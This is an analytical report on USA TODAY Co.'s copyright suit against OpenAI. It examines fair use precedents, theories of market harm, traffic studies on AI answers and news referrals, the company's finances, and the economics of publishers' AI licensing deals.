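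The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had been more cautious in a May 2025 report on AI training. The Office thought that training would often be transformative, but that whether it was fair use depended on which works a developer used, where it got them and how it limited the model's output. It concluded that commercial use of huge amounts of copyrighted work to produce competing content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the developer got the works illegally.

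The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that people remember what they read imperfectly, while developers make exact copies. This answers the Didion example better than anything the publishers have said publicly, although Didion also made exact copies.

The Justice Department told Stein not to defer to the report. It noted that the head of the Office is challenging her removal, and it criticized the report for treating training and outputs together. The department is right that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, but they can still be persuaded by an agency's reading, or by the Justice Department's.

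Stein also has dozens of private briefs to consider. How many briefs support each side matters less than whether any of them resolves the dispute over justification, which the courts that set the older precedents didn't have to address in a case like this.

### How USA TODAY Co.'s articles differ

OpenAI can argue against the *New York Times* that most of the works at issue are old, but it can't easily argue this against USA TODAY Co. More than 95% of the *Times* works predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds were published before 1981. *USA TODAY* did not exist until 1982. Some of the company's local papers are much older, but the public evidence about its training claim comes from web pages, most of which are probably from this century.

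This difference affects market harm more than the first three fair use factors. A 2016 article is no more expressive than a 1956 article, and OpenAI copied both for the same purpose. Recent news makes it slightly easier to argue that ChatGPT serves the same readers as a newspaper. But ChatGPT needs retrieval to provide this morning's news, and retrieval is a separate use from training.

Local reporting is valuable partly because nobody else does it. If the *Tennessean* is the only paper at a zoning hearing, a model can learn what happened there only from the *Tennessean*. OpenAI therefore has a reason to want the article, and the publishers can argue sympathetically that they did the work. Legally, though, being the only source may help OpenAI more than the publishers, because the outcome of the hearing is a fact that anyone may use. USA TODAY Co. would have a stronger case with its investigations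 and columns.

USA TODAY Co.'s paywalls could matter too. Alsup treated pirated books differently from purchased ones, and the Copyright Office thought that knowingly using illegally obtained works should count against a developer. The publishers would have a similar argument if OpenAI had used a stolen password to collect subscriber-only articles, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. If a paywall only hid the text in the reader's browser, a crawler could have saved the full article without breaking in. Such an article is neither pirated nor purchased, and no court has yet ruled on how to treat it.

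To use the paywall argument, USA TODAY Co. would need records of how each of its 19 papers restricted access when OpenAI or Common Crawl copied the paper's articles. If the records showed that a server sent an article only to logged-in users, and OpenAI's data still contained the full text, OpenAI would have to explain how it got the text.

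## Whether ChatGPT harms the market for newspapers

USA TODAY Co. has lost readers and revenue over the past year, while the *New York Times* has grown. The company can therefore argue market harm, the fourth fair use factor, more plausibly than the *Times*, the best-known plaintiff. But no public evidence shows that ChatGPT caused the losses, and many of the ways a chatbot could hurt a newspaper don't count as market harm under copyright law.

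Publishers describe three kinds of loss: readers use ChatGPT's answer in place of the article, OpenAI avoids license fees it would otherwise pay, and machine-written text floods the articles' market. Lawyers call the third kind dilution.

### What counts as market harm

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that market harm counts against fair use only when the new work replaces the original. If a parody is so cruel that nobody wants to hear the original again, that harm does not count.

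The Second Circuit added in the Google Books case that a loss of some sales, even if certain, is not enough. The effect on the market must be "meaningful or significant" and must come from copied expression.

Judges also ask what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. This helps newspapers, because a dozen chatbots that freely copied the *Indianapolis Star* could do it serious damage, even if one chatbot took too few of its readers for anyone to notice.

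The public benefit of the copying also matters. OpenAI can point to a billion users as evidence of that benefit. Newspapers can cite *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which the Second Circuit reasoned that free books would not benefit the public for long if they gave authors less reason to write. Reporting probably depends on steady income even more than writing novels does.

### Readers who stop at the answer

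According to OpenAI's September brief, the news publishers' experts say ChatGPT replaces news because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI replies that the Google Books court rejected this argument, since a newspaper doesn't own the information in its articles.

The invented *Tennessean* story about the Harlan Street bridge shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about the closure, 300 of them would otherwise have read the story on the paper's site, and 20 click through from the answer. The paper loses 280 readers, and the same advertising revenue, whatever form the answer takes. If ChatGPT replied with a bulleted list of facts, probably none of the 280 would count as market harm. If it replied with a close paraphrase that kept the story's order and ironic ending, most of them might.

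The publishers' best response is that people rarely go to a newspaper for a single fact. They want someone to choose what matters, explain it and quote the right people, and a thorough ChatGPT answer can replace all of that. This argument works when the answer borrows an article's selection and phrasing, but it is weaker when ChatGPT draws on several sources and writes its own explanation.

Lost readers are also much easier to attribute to retrieval than to training. A model trained on a 2017 article about a water dispute can't take many readers from that article in 2026, because few people still read it. OpenAI's argument about the *Times*'s old articles also applies to most web pages a few years old, including USA TODAY Co.'s.

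Some of the publishers' evidence concerns products other than ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, they cite Microsoft records showing that people clicked through to the *Times*, *Daily News* and Ziff Davis sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results. The public version omits the figures. The publishers also list tools that outside developers built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. A tool that delivers subscriber-only articles is a very direct substitute, but the names don't show how well these tools worked or how many people used them.

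The publishers also quote the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage automated traffic. He said that in 2015 Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a website. By June 2025 the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI. These ratios explain why publishers feel cheated, but they don't measure lost readers, because OpenAI could copy 1,500 pages for training and send a website one visitor without drawing any readers away from it.

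### License fees OpenAI did not pay

If OpenAI copies a newspaper's articles without paying, the newspaper loses the fee it could have charged for a license. But the same is true in every fair use case, because nobody pays for a fair use. If an unpaid fee always counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor would always favor the copyright owner.

The Second Circuit tried to avoid this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). A scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal for his files. The court counted the publishers' lost licensing fees as market harm because publishers already sold photocopying licenses through a central clearinghouse. It limited the rule to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". One of the three judges dissented and thought the reasoning was still circular.

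*Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) then narrowed the rule. A publisher had printed small images of seven concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a fee with the posters' owner. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and held that the owner couldn't claim fees for it, because an owner can't prevent a transformative use just by starting to sell licenses for it.

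Whether the fees count therefore depends heavily on the first factor. *Bill Graham* probably rules out the lost fees if Stein finds that training is highly transformative, while *Texaco* allows him to count them if he finds that it serves much the same purpose as the articles. After finding training transformative, Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count fees for it, and Chhabria thought it "irrelevant" whether a market for training licenses existed.

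By contrast, Sag (2025) notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge in the Ross case counted harm to Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data. That ruling still fits the pattern, because the judge had found that Ross's use was not transformative.

OpenAI calls the demand for fees circular, but its own argument is also circular if it assumes that it never needed a license in order to prove that training is fair use. Under the *Texaco* test, a judge can at least investigate whether buyers and sellers of such licenses exist.

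USA TODAY Co. has licensed its journalism to other AI companies, and OpenAI has partnerships with publishers. In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) says it expects them to cite such deals and argues that the deals change nothing. It also argues that one book is such a tiny part of the training data that negotiating a license would cost more than the book is worth.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, supports neither side, but its arguments about licensing favor OpenAI. Sag argues that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses and that licensing content "at internet scale" is impossible. He also argues that a license bought to gain access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, doesn't prove that a broader market exists.

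The publishers, who filed their main briefs before Sag filed his, take the opposite view and point to the AI developers that already pay for news. Sag's point about access is a good answer to part of their argument. If an AI company pays for a live feed of new articles and the right to display excerpts, the price is weak evidence of what it would pay to train on old pages that anyone can visit.

His point about scale is less convincing for a company like USA TODAY Co., because one contract could cover hundreds of thousands of articles from 19 newspapers and would cost little compared with training a model. By contrast, OpenAI could never negotiate with everyone who has posted on the internet, and a license for a single novel may not justify the legal fees.

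The company's claim to lost fees is stronger for retrieval. In *Fox News v. TVEyes*, the Second Circuit accepted that TVEyes' clip service was somewhat transformative but still counted the fees Fox had lost. TVEyes' success showed that clients would pay for such a service, and TVEyes had kept money that Fox could have earned. USA TODAY Co. can make a similar argument if ChatGPT's answers reproduce its articles, but not if they only report facts.

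### Competition from generated articles

The theory behind a dilution claim is that OpenAI used newspapers' work to build a system that produces enormous amounts of competing text, which lowers the value of the newspapers' own work. The claim doesn't require ChatGPT to copy any particular article.

The two California judges disagreed about whether competition from AI-generated works counts as market harm. Alsup thought authors had no more right to complain about competing books from an AI model than about competition from schoolchildren who had learned to write well. Chhabria thought generated works were a different kind of threat because a model can produce so many so quickly. He suggested that this dilution of the market could defeat a fair use defense with enough evidence, but the authors suing Meta had almost none. The US Copyright Office also took dilution seriously in its 2025 report,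 while acknowledging that the idea was new.

The news publishers have tried to supply the evidence missing in *Kadrey*. They focus on what they call pink slime, meaning low-quality or plagiarized articles on websites that pose as local news outlets. According to PPC Land, they calculate from OpenAI's published prices that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate, or less than a cent each. Their example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

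A site like that could hurt the *Des Moines Register* without copying a word of it. It could appear above the paper in search results, earn advertising revenue from readers who can't tell the difference, and make people trust local news less. The publishers quote Chhabria's suggestion that news may be more vulnerable to this sort of competition than other writing. He is probably right. Unlike readers who want a novel by George R.R. Martin, people who want to know whether the school levy passed may not care who wrote the story.

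If readers will accept any source for the result of a vote, they want a fact, which the newspaper doesn't own. The harm from losing those readers to ChatGPT may therefore not count under copyright law.

OpenAI argues that Second Circuit law rules out the dilution theory, because HathiTrust, Google Books and other decisions count only harm from the use of protected expression. It quotes the copyright scholar William Patry, who called the theory "nuts". Patry's treatise is influential, though he also worked for years as a copyright lawyer at Google. None of the Second Circuit cases involved a machine that generates text, so Stein could find that they don't settle the question, but following them would be his easiest course.

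Sag also doubts the theory, because he considers dilution a speculative, collective harm that fits poorly with copyright, which gives rights to the owners of individual works. If generated text makes all local journalism slightly less valuable, it is hard to say how much value one *Courier Journal* article has lost. But he thinks "indirect expressive substitution" may count as harm in appropriate circumstances. The term presumably refers to a new work that meets the demand for someone's expression without reproducing it. Several other outside briefs also attack dilution, according to Rijo.

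Even if Stein accepted the theory, the publishers would have to connect the flood of articles to the copying. The operator of a fake news site might use another company's model. A model trained without any USA TODAY Co. articles could also write a passable report on a council meeting from the minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how its models help such sites. Without records like those, the example of Prism News doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the problem.

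The book authors make a similar argument, and the Authors Guild says their brief describes "a torrent of AI-generated books". In response, OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference. This is useful evidence that training on a book doesn't hurt that book in particular. But large numbers of generated novels would hurt both groups of books, so the comparison can't rule out market dilution.

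### The Goldfarb study

OpenAI's main evidence on newspaper readers is a study by Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired. He used data on individuals' web browsing to see whether they visited the publishers' sites less after starting to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says he found no effect. Too few people in the data visited the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept for this method to work, so he studied those sites' overall traffic instead and again found no effect.

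The study follows the same people over time, which removes much of the bias that would come from comparing ChatGPT users with everyone else. ChatGPT users are probably younger and spend more time online, so their news habits would differ even without ChatGPT.

OpenAI acknowledges in its brief that the publishers' experts criticized the study, but it doesn't describe their objections. The publishers' own evidence on market harm is largely redacted. OpenAI also says that the publishers offered no analysis of their own to show that ChatGPT had reduced their traffic. It says plaintiffs in the litigation withdrew a study in October because their lawyers had not disclosed that they paid for it. OpenAI doesn't name that study, so it may not be about traffic.

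OpenAI's summary of the study gives no margin of error, so readers can't tell how small a change the study could detect. If people visited a newspaper's site ten times a month before they tried ChatGPT and 9.7 times afterward, the paper would have lost 3% of their visits. A study that can measure changes only to within 5% could not distinguish that loss from no change.

People may also start using ChatGPT well before it could replace a newspaper for them. A person who signed up in early 2023 to draft emails might not have asked about the news until 2025. If the study treats all the months after sign-up alike, it could miss a recent change.

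A reliable finding that ChatGPT use doesn't reduce news reading would still be strong evidence for OpenAI. It would cover every use of ChatGPT, lawful or not, and if all those uses together don't reduce reading, the small share of answers that copy articles is unlikely to. But the study can't show whether OpenAI cost publishers license fees, and it can't detect dilution that affects people who never use ChatGPT. It also didn't cover USA TODAY Co.'s newspapers.

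OpenAI adds that its opponents are doing well. The *Times* passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5% that year, although Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million in August 2026. These figures are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because the *Times* might have grown faster without ChatGPT and USA TODAY Co. might have shrunk anyway.

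### Independent research on AI and news traffic

Chatbots could reduce or increase news reading, according to the economics research slides for *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*. People might ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine, and so visit fewer publishers. But they might also distrust the chatbot's answers and check them, or find it easier to start researching a subject and end up reading more.

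Most of the independent evidence of lost traffic concerns Google, which now puts AI summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results. OpenAI isn't responsible for these summaries.

| What researchers measured | AI product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks through to publishers, in a randomized study | Google AI Overviews | Down 39.8% |
| Unpaid search traffic to 44 large US publishers | Google AI Overviews | Up 5% since the feature launched |
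| Page views from Google Search, December 2024 to December 2025 | Google Search, with or without summaries | Down 34% |
| Page views from ChatGPT links over the same period | ChatGPT | Up more than 200% |
| Visits to publishers after they blocked AI crawlers | Several companies' products | Down 23.1% in one estimate and 7% in a later one |

The randomized study is the best evidence that an AI answer can keep people from clicking. PPC Land (2026) reported it alongside the finding about 44 publishers, which seems to conflict with it. Both could be true, because large, familiar brands may have gained search traffic for other reasons while losing clicks on pages with summaries. USA TODAY Co. could use the randomized study to argue that ChatGPT's answers have a similar effect. But the effect may not carry over, because Google shows users a page of links, and someone who opens ChatGPT may never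 have planned to visit a news site.

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported that chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' referrals, despite ChatGPT's rapid growth. It also reported that publishers' total page views, as measured by the analytics company Chartbeat, fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, a normal change for a year without a major election. Publishers lost Google traffic, but they seem to have replaced much of it.

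ChatGPT's referrals to news publishers rose from under 1 million in the first five months of 2024 to more than 25 million in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the measurement company Similarweb cited by MediaPost. The 2025 total averages about 5 million a month across the whole industry. These figures don't include people who read ChatGPT's answer without clicking through to a publisher.

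About 80% of top news publishers block AI crawlers, according to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired*. Publishers began blocking at different times, so researchers could compare those that had blocked the crawlers with those that had not yet done so. Blocking seemed to reduce visits by 23.1%. The researchers also found no sudden collapse in news traffic when ChatGPT or Google's summaries appeared. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* describes an analysis of data through February 2026 that found a much smaller loss.

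OpenAI could cite this research to argue that its products help newspapers. But if chatbots supply less than 1% of referrals, losing their links can't directly explain a drop of 7%, let alone 23%. Some of the lost visits may have come from bots, or publishers that blocked early may have lost visits anyway. The gap between the two estimates is another reason for caution.

### USA TODAY Co.'s missing visitors

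USA TODAY Co. averaged 187 million monthly visitors in the third quarter of 2025 and 180 million in the first quarter of 2026. The average fell 12% to 158 million in the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land reported that an analyst asked about the drop on the company's August earnings call. Kristin Roberts, who runs the company's US media business, blamed lower referrals from traditional search, which she attributed to changes in how people discover content.

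OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote Roberts. Search referrals can fall because Google's summaries answer the question, because Google changes its rankings, or because people ask ChatGPT instead. OpenAI is responsible only for the last. Roberts's explanation is broad enough to include it, but she didn't name ChatGPT, and her company had a strong reason at the time to be accurate with investors.

The visitor figures also include many publications that aren't in the lawsuit. About 51 million of the 158 million visitors went to the company's British sites, which aren't part of the case, and the other 107 million went to more than 200 American titles. To prove a loss on the 19 newspapers in the case, the company would need separate figures for each. A single quarter can also be misleading, since the first quarter of 2026 included the Winter Olympics.

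USA TODAY Co.'s digital advertising revenue in the second quarter was $79.8 million, down $8.1 million from a year earlier. Trisha Gosser, the company's finance chief, attributed the fall to three causes of about equal size: search, the loss of an advertising partner, and a policy change at another company's platform. Search therefore accounted for roughly $2.7 million of the fall, and OpenAI's share of that is unknown.

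Other statements by the company could hurt its case. Michael Reed, the chief executive, said that search brings in little revenue and that many of the visitors it sends never return. Digital-only subscriptions fell 16% in a year, but it would be difficult to blame ChatGPT for that, because the company had chosen to accept losing subscribers when it raised prices and cut discounts. Its revenue from those subscriptions rose 6.8%.

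USA TODAY Co. has one argument about market harm that many newspapers lack. Its sites have offered DeeperDive, an AI question-answering tool, since September 2025, and readers have asked it more than 50 million questions. The company can argue that it already serves a market for AI answers based on its journalism, and that ChatGPT competes in that market using the same articles. OpenAI would reply that anyone may compete to supply facts. It could also point to USA TODAY Co.'s own tests, in which pages with DeeperDive earned more advertising revenue per visit.

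### What the company would have to prove

To prove market harm from lost readers, USA TODAY Co. would need to show that people who would have read its articles read ChatGPT's answers instead, and that those answers used the articles' expression. It can't establish either point from company-wide traffic figures.

OpenAI's records might show whether ChatGPT harms the market for newspapers. USA TODAY Co. could ask for every answer that drew on the *Detroit Free Press*, for example, and check how closely each followed the article and how often users clicked the link. It could then compare the click rates for close paraphrases and for answers that gave only facts. If OpenAI ever tested shorter answers or more prominent links on a random group of users, the results would be stronger evidence, because any difference in clicks could be attributed to the change. The publishers' comparison of Copilot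 and Bing is a rougher version of the same idea.

USA TODAY Co. may not need to separate OpenAI's effect from Google's as strictly as this suggests. Since judges ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, it could argue that AI summaries from any company show the effects of unlicensed copying. OpenAI responds that widespread use of facts doesn't harm anything copyright protects, and that publishers who object can block its crawlers.

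Second Circuit law also supports the publishers' argument that OpenAI must prove there was no market harm. In *Hachette*, the Internet Archive's expert reports found no sign of harm to book publishers' sales, and the book publishers had no comparable data. The court still ruled for the book publishers because it thought free copies of whole books would obviously replace paid ones.

OpenAI is in a better position than the Internet Archive was in *Hachette*. It isn't obvious that a chatbot people use for recipes, code and homework replaces the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*, so a judge would have less reason to set Goldfarb's study aside. An answer that reproduced most of an article would be closer to *Hachette*, and a judge might then find market harm on common sense alone.

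*Kadrey* shows that it is risky for plaintiffs to rely on the defendant's burden of proof alone. Meta also had to prove fair use, but it offered evidence that its model had not reduced the plaintiffs' book sales, and the plaintiffs had almost no evidence to the contrary.

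## Licensing deals and the choice to sue

USA TODAY Co. announced contracts to license its journalism to Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta in 2025, then sued OpenAI in 2026. Several other large publishers have also licensed their work to some AI companies while suing others. The prices they can charge depend partly on whether AI companies need permission to use their work, which the courts haven't settled.

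### The contracts with Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta

USA TODAY Co., then called Gannett, announced the Perplexity contract in July 2025 in *USA TODAY Network and Perplexity Announce Strategic AI Content Licensing Ageement*. It announced the Microsoft contract with its quarterly results on October 30 (Gannett, 2025). That contract appears to be for Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers earn money when AI products use their content. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) named USA TODAY Co. as one of the marketplace's launch partners. The company announced the Meta contract in December, under its new name.

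| AI company | Articles covered | Where they appear | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | *USA TODAY* and more than 200 local titles | AI search and the Comet web browser | A share of advertising revenue, and use of Perplexity's software |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Microsoft's AI products, starting with Copilot | Depends on use; rates undisclosed |
| Meta | New and archived articles from *USA TODAY*, more than 200 local titles and the company's sports network | Meta AI's answers, with links | Undisclosed |

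The announcements of the Perplexity and Meta deals describe articles appearing in answers and don't mention training. Perplexity probably didn't buy training rights. Its lawyers told another newspaper group in 2025 that it "does not train any models" with that group's content, according to Tobitt.

Meta's contract covers archived articles, which are useful for training, so Meta is more likely to have bought the right to train on articles. But a chatbot can also use an old article to answer a question about a past election, so access to the archive doesn't prove that Meta is allowed to train on it.

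Michael Reed, the chief executive, clearly thinks the company can sell training rights. In the spring of 2026 he told investors that it was digitizing more of its archives, material that "hasn't been available for training". Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1* reported that he expected current news to become more valuable than the archive, which can be used only once to train a model. That limit applies to each model separately. A developer can train each new model on the same archive, and the contract determines whether the publisher gets paid again.

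The Perplexity and Meta contracts cover more than ten times as many titles as the lawsuit. A publisher can license an article without registering its copyright, so the contracts can include small papers whose articles the company may not be able to sue over.

### What the contracts bring in

USA TODAY Co. reports its AI revenue under "digital other", which also includes syndication, other licensing and commissions on sales through its links. Revenue in this category rose 125.6% from a year earlier to $33.75 million in the first quarter of 2026. Reed said AI deals had a "notable impact", but the company did not disclose their share.

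Without this increase, the company's total digital revenue would have fallen by nearly $6 million that quarter instead of growing by about $13 million.

PPC Land's headline *USA Today Co makes more money from AI than ads* (2026) is an overstatement, at least if "ads" means all advertising. Even all "digital other" revenue was less than half of the $79.8 million the company earned from digital advertising in the following quarter.

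Executives warned investors in the spring that licensing income would be "lumpy". "Digital other" revenue then fell 37% between the first and third quarters, to $21.3 million, though it was still 24.8% higher than a year earlier, according to *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026).

Accounting may explain some of the swing. A publisher that delivers an existing archive can often record much of the fee at once, while payments that depend on use arrive gradually. The company hasn't said whether this happened.

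On the November earnings call, Reed said he expected to announce at least one AI licensing agreement, and possibly two, before the end of the year, but acknowledged that deals had slowed across the industry. Trisha Gosser, the finance chief, said the timing of expected AI deals was one reason the company had lowered its revenue forecast for the year, although falling advertising revenue was a larger problem.

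There is no public report of the executives discussing the OpenAI suit on that call. 24/7 Wall St. covered the company's case against Google at length in its summary of the results but didn't mention OpenAI. This may be because the Google case, which has a trial date, is further along.

At the third-quarter rate, the entire "digital other" line would bring in about $85 million a year. The $250 million the company seeks from OpenAI equals nearly three years of that revenue, and many more years of whatever part comes from AI.

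### Why the suit leaves out Microsoft

The contract with Microsoft is the most likely reason that USA TODAY Co. didn't sue Microsoft, though neither company has confirmed this. Rothwell Figg had already sued Microsoft on behalf of two groups of newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital. The firm could have reused much of that work, so leaving Microsoft out was probably the client's choice.

USA TODAY Co.'s 2025 contract with Microsoft might prevent it from suing Microsoft. License buyers often ask sellers to give up claims over past use, and Microsoft may have done so here. Even without such a promise, USA TODAY Co. would have a good reason not to sue a customer that it hopes will buy more. The two companies were already working together in October 2024, when the USA TODAY Network was among the first publishers to supply articles for Copilot Daily, Microsoft's spoken news summary.

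None of the publishers that Tobitt lists as having deals with Microsoft appears in her list of those suing it. But Ziff Davis also left Microsoft out of its suit, and she lists no deal between the two. A publisher might also sue only OpenAI because fighting two defendants costs more than fighting one, or because Stein had already dismissed claims that Microsoft removed credits from articles.

Because USA TODAY Co. left Microsoft out of the suit, it can't recover damages in this case for Copilot's answers or for the copies in Bing's index, and it has no second defendant to help pay a large judgment. It can still demand documents from Microsoft as an outside witness, which could be awkward because the two companies do business together.

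### Whether the company negotiated with OpenAI

There is no public report that USA TODAY Co. and OpenAI discussed a license before the suit. Reed told investors in the spring that the company was pursuing deals with "foundational model providers", among others. That phrase could include OpenAI, but it could just as easily mean Google or Amazon.

Other publishers' talks are better documented. NPR reported in August 2023 that licensing negotiations between OpenAI and the *New York Times* had turned acrimonious, according to Michigan Public's *'New York Times' sues ChatGPT creator OpenAI, Microsoft, for copyright infringement* (2023). CNN says it tried to reach a deal with Perplexity in 2025, before suing it, and argues that those talks show Perplexity knew it didn't have permission.

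USA TODAY Co. could make the same argument if it turns out that it negotiated with OpenAI, but the argument has limited force against a fair use defense. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the rap group had asked for permission and the song's owner had refused. The Supreme Court held that the request didn't count against the group, since someone who believes a use is fair may still ask in order to avoid a lawsuit.

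If there were no talks, OpenAI's general approach to publishers doesn't explain why. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who used to work at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. But in the United States, OpenAI has signed with the Associated Press, News Corp, the *Washington Post*, Hearst, Condé Nast, Vox Media and others. OpenAI may have decided that it had enough American news or that USA TODAY Co. wanted too much money for its articles, but these are guesses.

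### What other publishers get paid

By December 2025 OpenAI had licensing agreements with nearly twenty media groups, according to CJR. The table compares four of those agreements with two deals that publishers made with other AI companies. Most of the prices come from press reports, not from the companies.

| Publisher | AI company | What the AI company gets | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI, 2023 | Part of the AP's text archive | Undisclosed |
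| Axel Springer | OpenAI, 2023 | Articles for training and for summaries in ChatGPT | Tens of millions of euros |
| News Corp | OpenAI, 2024 | Current and archived articles | More than $250 million over five years |
| *Washington Post* | OpenAI, 2025 | Summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT | Undisclosed |
| *New York Times* | Amazon, 2025 | Articles for training and for excerpts in Amazon's products | $20 million to $25 million a year |
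| News Corp | Meta, 2026 | Articles for Meta's AI products | Up to $50 million a year |

In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organizations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their work, according to Tobitt. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, seems to be an exception. Its deal averages at least $50 million a year, ten times the top of that range, though part of it reportedly consists of credits for using OpenAI's technology.

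These prices are hard to compare because the contracts cover different things. An AI company may be buying the right to train on articles, a live feed of them, permission to quote them or protection from a lawsuit, and the publishers rarely say how much they charged for each.

USA TODAY Co. wants about as much from OpenAI as News Corp reportedly gets over five years, though News Corp's deal also covers future articles, while USA TODAY Co. is suing over past copying. But if OpenAI had offered USA TODAY Co. $5 million a year, the decision to sue would be easy to understand, because the company would have needed 50 years to collect $250 million.

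### What a publisher gives up by suing or signing

A publisher that sues instead of signing a licensing deal gives up early payment and may spend years in court without winning anything. The *Times* has been in court since 2023 and still has no ruling on fair use. It reported spending $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024.

Suppose OpenAI offered a publisher $5 million a year for five years, and suing meant giving up that offer and spending $20 million on legal fees. Suing would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than $45 million on average. The publisher would need better than an 18% chance of winning if a win were worth $250 million, and better than a 90% chance if it were worth $50 million.

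This calculation leaves out settlements and the years of waiting, and it assumes there was an offer. USA TODAY Co.'s costs could be lower than the *Times*'s because its lawyers have already litigated similar claims, but waiting is a burden for a heavily indebted company that had only $68.2 million in cash at the end of September.

A lawsuit can also be a way to get a better contract. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing, told The Media Copilot that he thinks OpenAI may settle with the *Times* (*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). But OpenAI has a reason to resist settling, because every publisher that wins a good contract by suing encourages others to sue.

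Publishers that sign early may get less than their work is worth. The journalist Kari McMahon argued that "knee-jerk" deals could also make it harder for the industry to agree on licensing standards. But a publisher that holds out for a better price may find that the AI company has already bought similar news from a competitor.

A contract gives a publisher some control over how an AI company uses its articles. It can limit the use to certain products, or require links and regular reports on which articles appeared. Without a contract, a publisher can do little more than try to block crawlers.

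To get that control, a publisher has to permit the uses covered by the license. If a contract lets Meta AI summarize the *Indianapolis Star*, USA TODAY Co. can't complain when readers are satisfied with the summary. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people say they consistently click the source links in AI search answers, and 28% say they rarely or never do. A fixed fee or a payment for each use is therefore safer for a publisher than counting on links to replace the readers it loses.

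A publisher can avoid some of this tradeoff by licensing to one AI company and suing another. The *Times* gets $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon, roughly twice what it reported spending on AI litigation in 2024, and can still sue OpenAI and Microsoft. The Guardian, Condé Nast, Vox Media and *The Atlantic* all have deals with OpenAI and have sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company. News Corp licenses to OpenAI and Meta but is suing Perplexity, which is one of USA TODAY Co.'s customers. Publishers seem to differ more over which AI companies have paid for news than over whether AI companies may use it.

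This approach also gives USA TODAY Co. evidence for its claim to lost license fees, if the law counts those as harm. But OpenAI will probably demand to see the contracts, and if Microsoft and Meta paid little, the terms could hurt the publisher's case.

### How a fair use ruling could change the price

An AI company that isn't sure it needs a license may buy one as insurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that a court will make it pay a publisher $30 million for training. It might pay up to $12 million now to remove that risk. If the court then ruled that training was fair use, the next buyer would have no need for this insurance, but a ruling against fair use could raise the price toward $30 million.

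Publishers that sold training rights early were paid while the legal outcome was uncertain, and a ruling against publishers would affect them mainly when their contracts came up for renewal. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI, for example, runs until about 2029. USA TODAY Co. has no known contract with OpenAI to protect it if it loses.

Archives would still have value even if OpenAI won completely on training, because fair use can excuse copying but doesn't require a publisher to provide the material. If the *Des Moines Register* has decades of pages that exist only on paper or microfilm, an AI company would still need cooperation from the newspaper, or from a library that holds copies, to train on them. Reed's plan to digitize more of the archives therefore makes sense whichever side wins.

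A ruling on retrieval could matter more to the company's current income, because its announced contracts mostly cover using articles in answers. If Stein held that fetching articles for ChatGPT was fair use, Perplexity and Microsoft could question whether they need to keep paying for something similar. They might still pay for a reliable feed, paywalled articles or the right to reproduce longer passages. If he ruled against OpenAI on retrieval, USA TODAY Co. could ask for more money when it renewed its contracts.

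The licensing market is already shifting in a way that fits Reed's view that current news will be worth more than archives. Kelly has found that training is becoming less common in the deals he tracks, according to The Media Copilot. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) wrote in October that the large deals by OpenAI, Meta and Amazon seemed to be slowing, while AI companies were starting to pay publishers whose content appears in answers.

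AI companies may be waiting for the Manhattan rulings before they sign more deals, or they may already have deals with the publishers they want most. Deals have slowed but not stopped. On November 30, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the magazine publisher had signed a multi-year agreement.

A win for the *Times* would let every publisher charge more for a license, including those that never sued, while a loss would weaken every publisher's bargaining position. USA TODAY Co.'s own suit adds a claim to money for past copying and gives OpenAI a reason to negotiate with the company directly.

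### How small publishers fare

Most news publishers can't afford a formal deal or a lawsuit, according to CJR. A weekly paper with three reporters couldn't spend what the *Times* spends on lawyers, and an AI company has little reason to negotiate a separate contract for a few thousand articles.

Small publishers can sue together. The nearly 400 local papers in the June 2026 suit that Constantin described can share lawyers, experts and evidence. They still have to prove which articles each paper owns, and many small papers may never have registered their copyrights.

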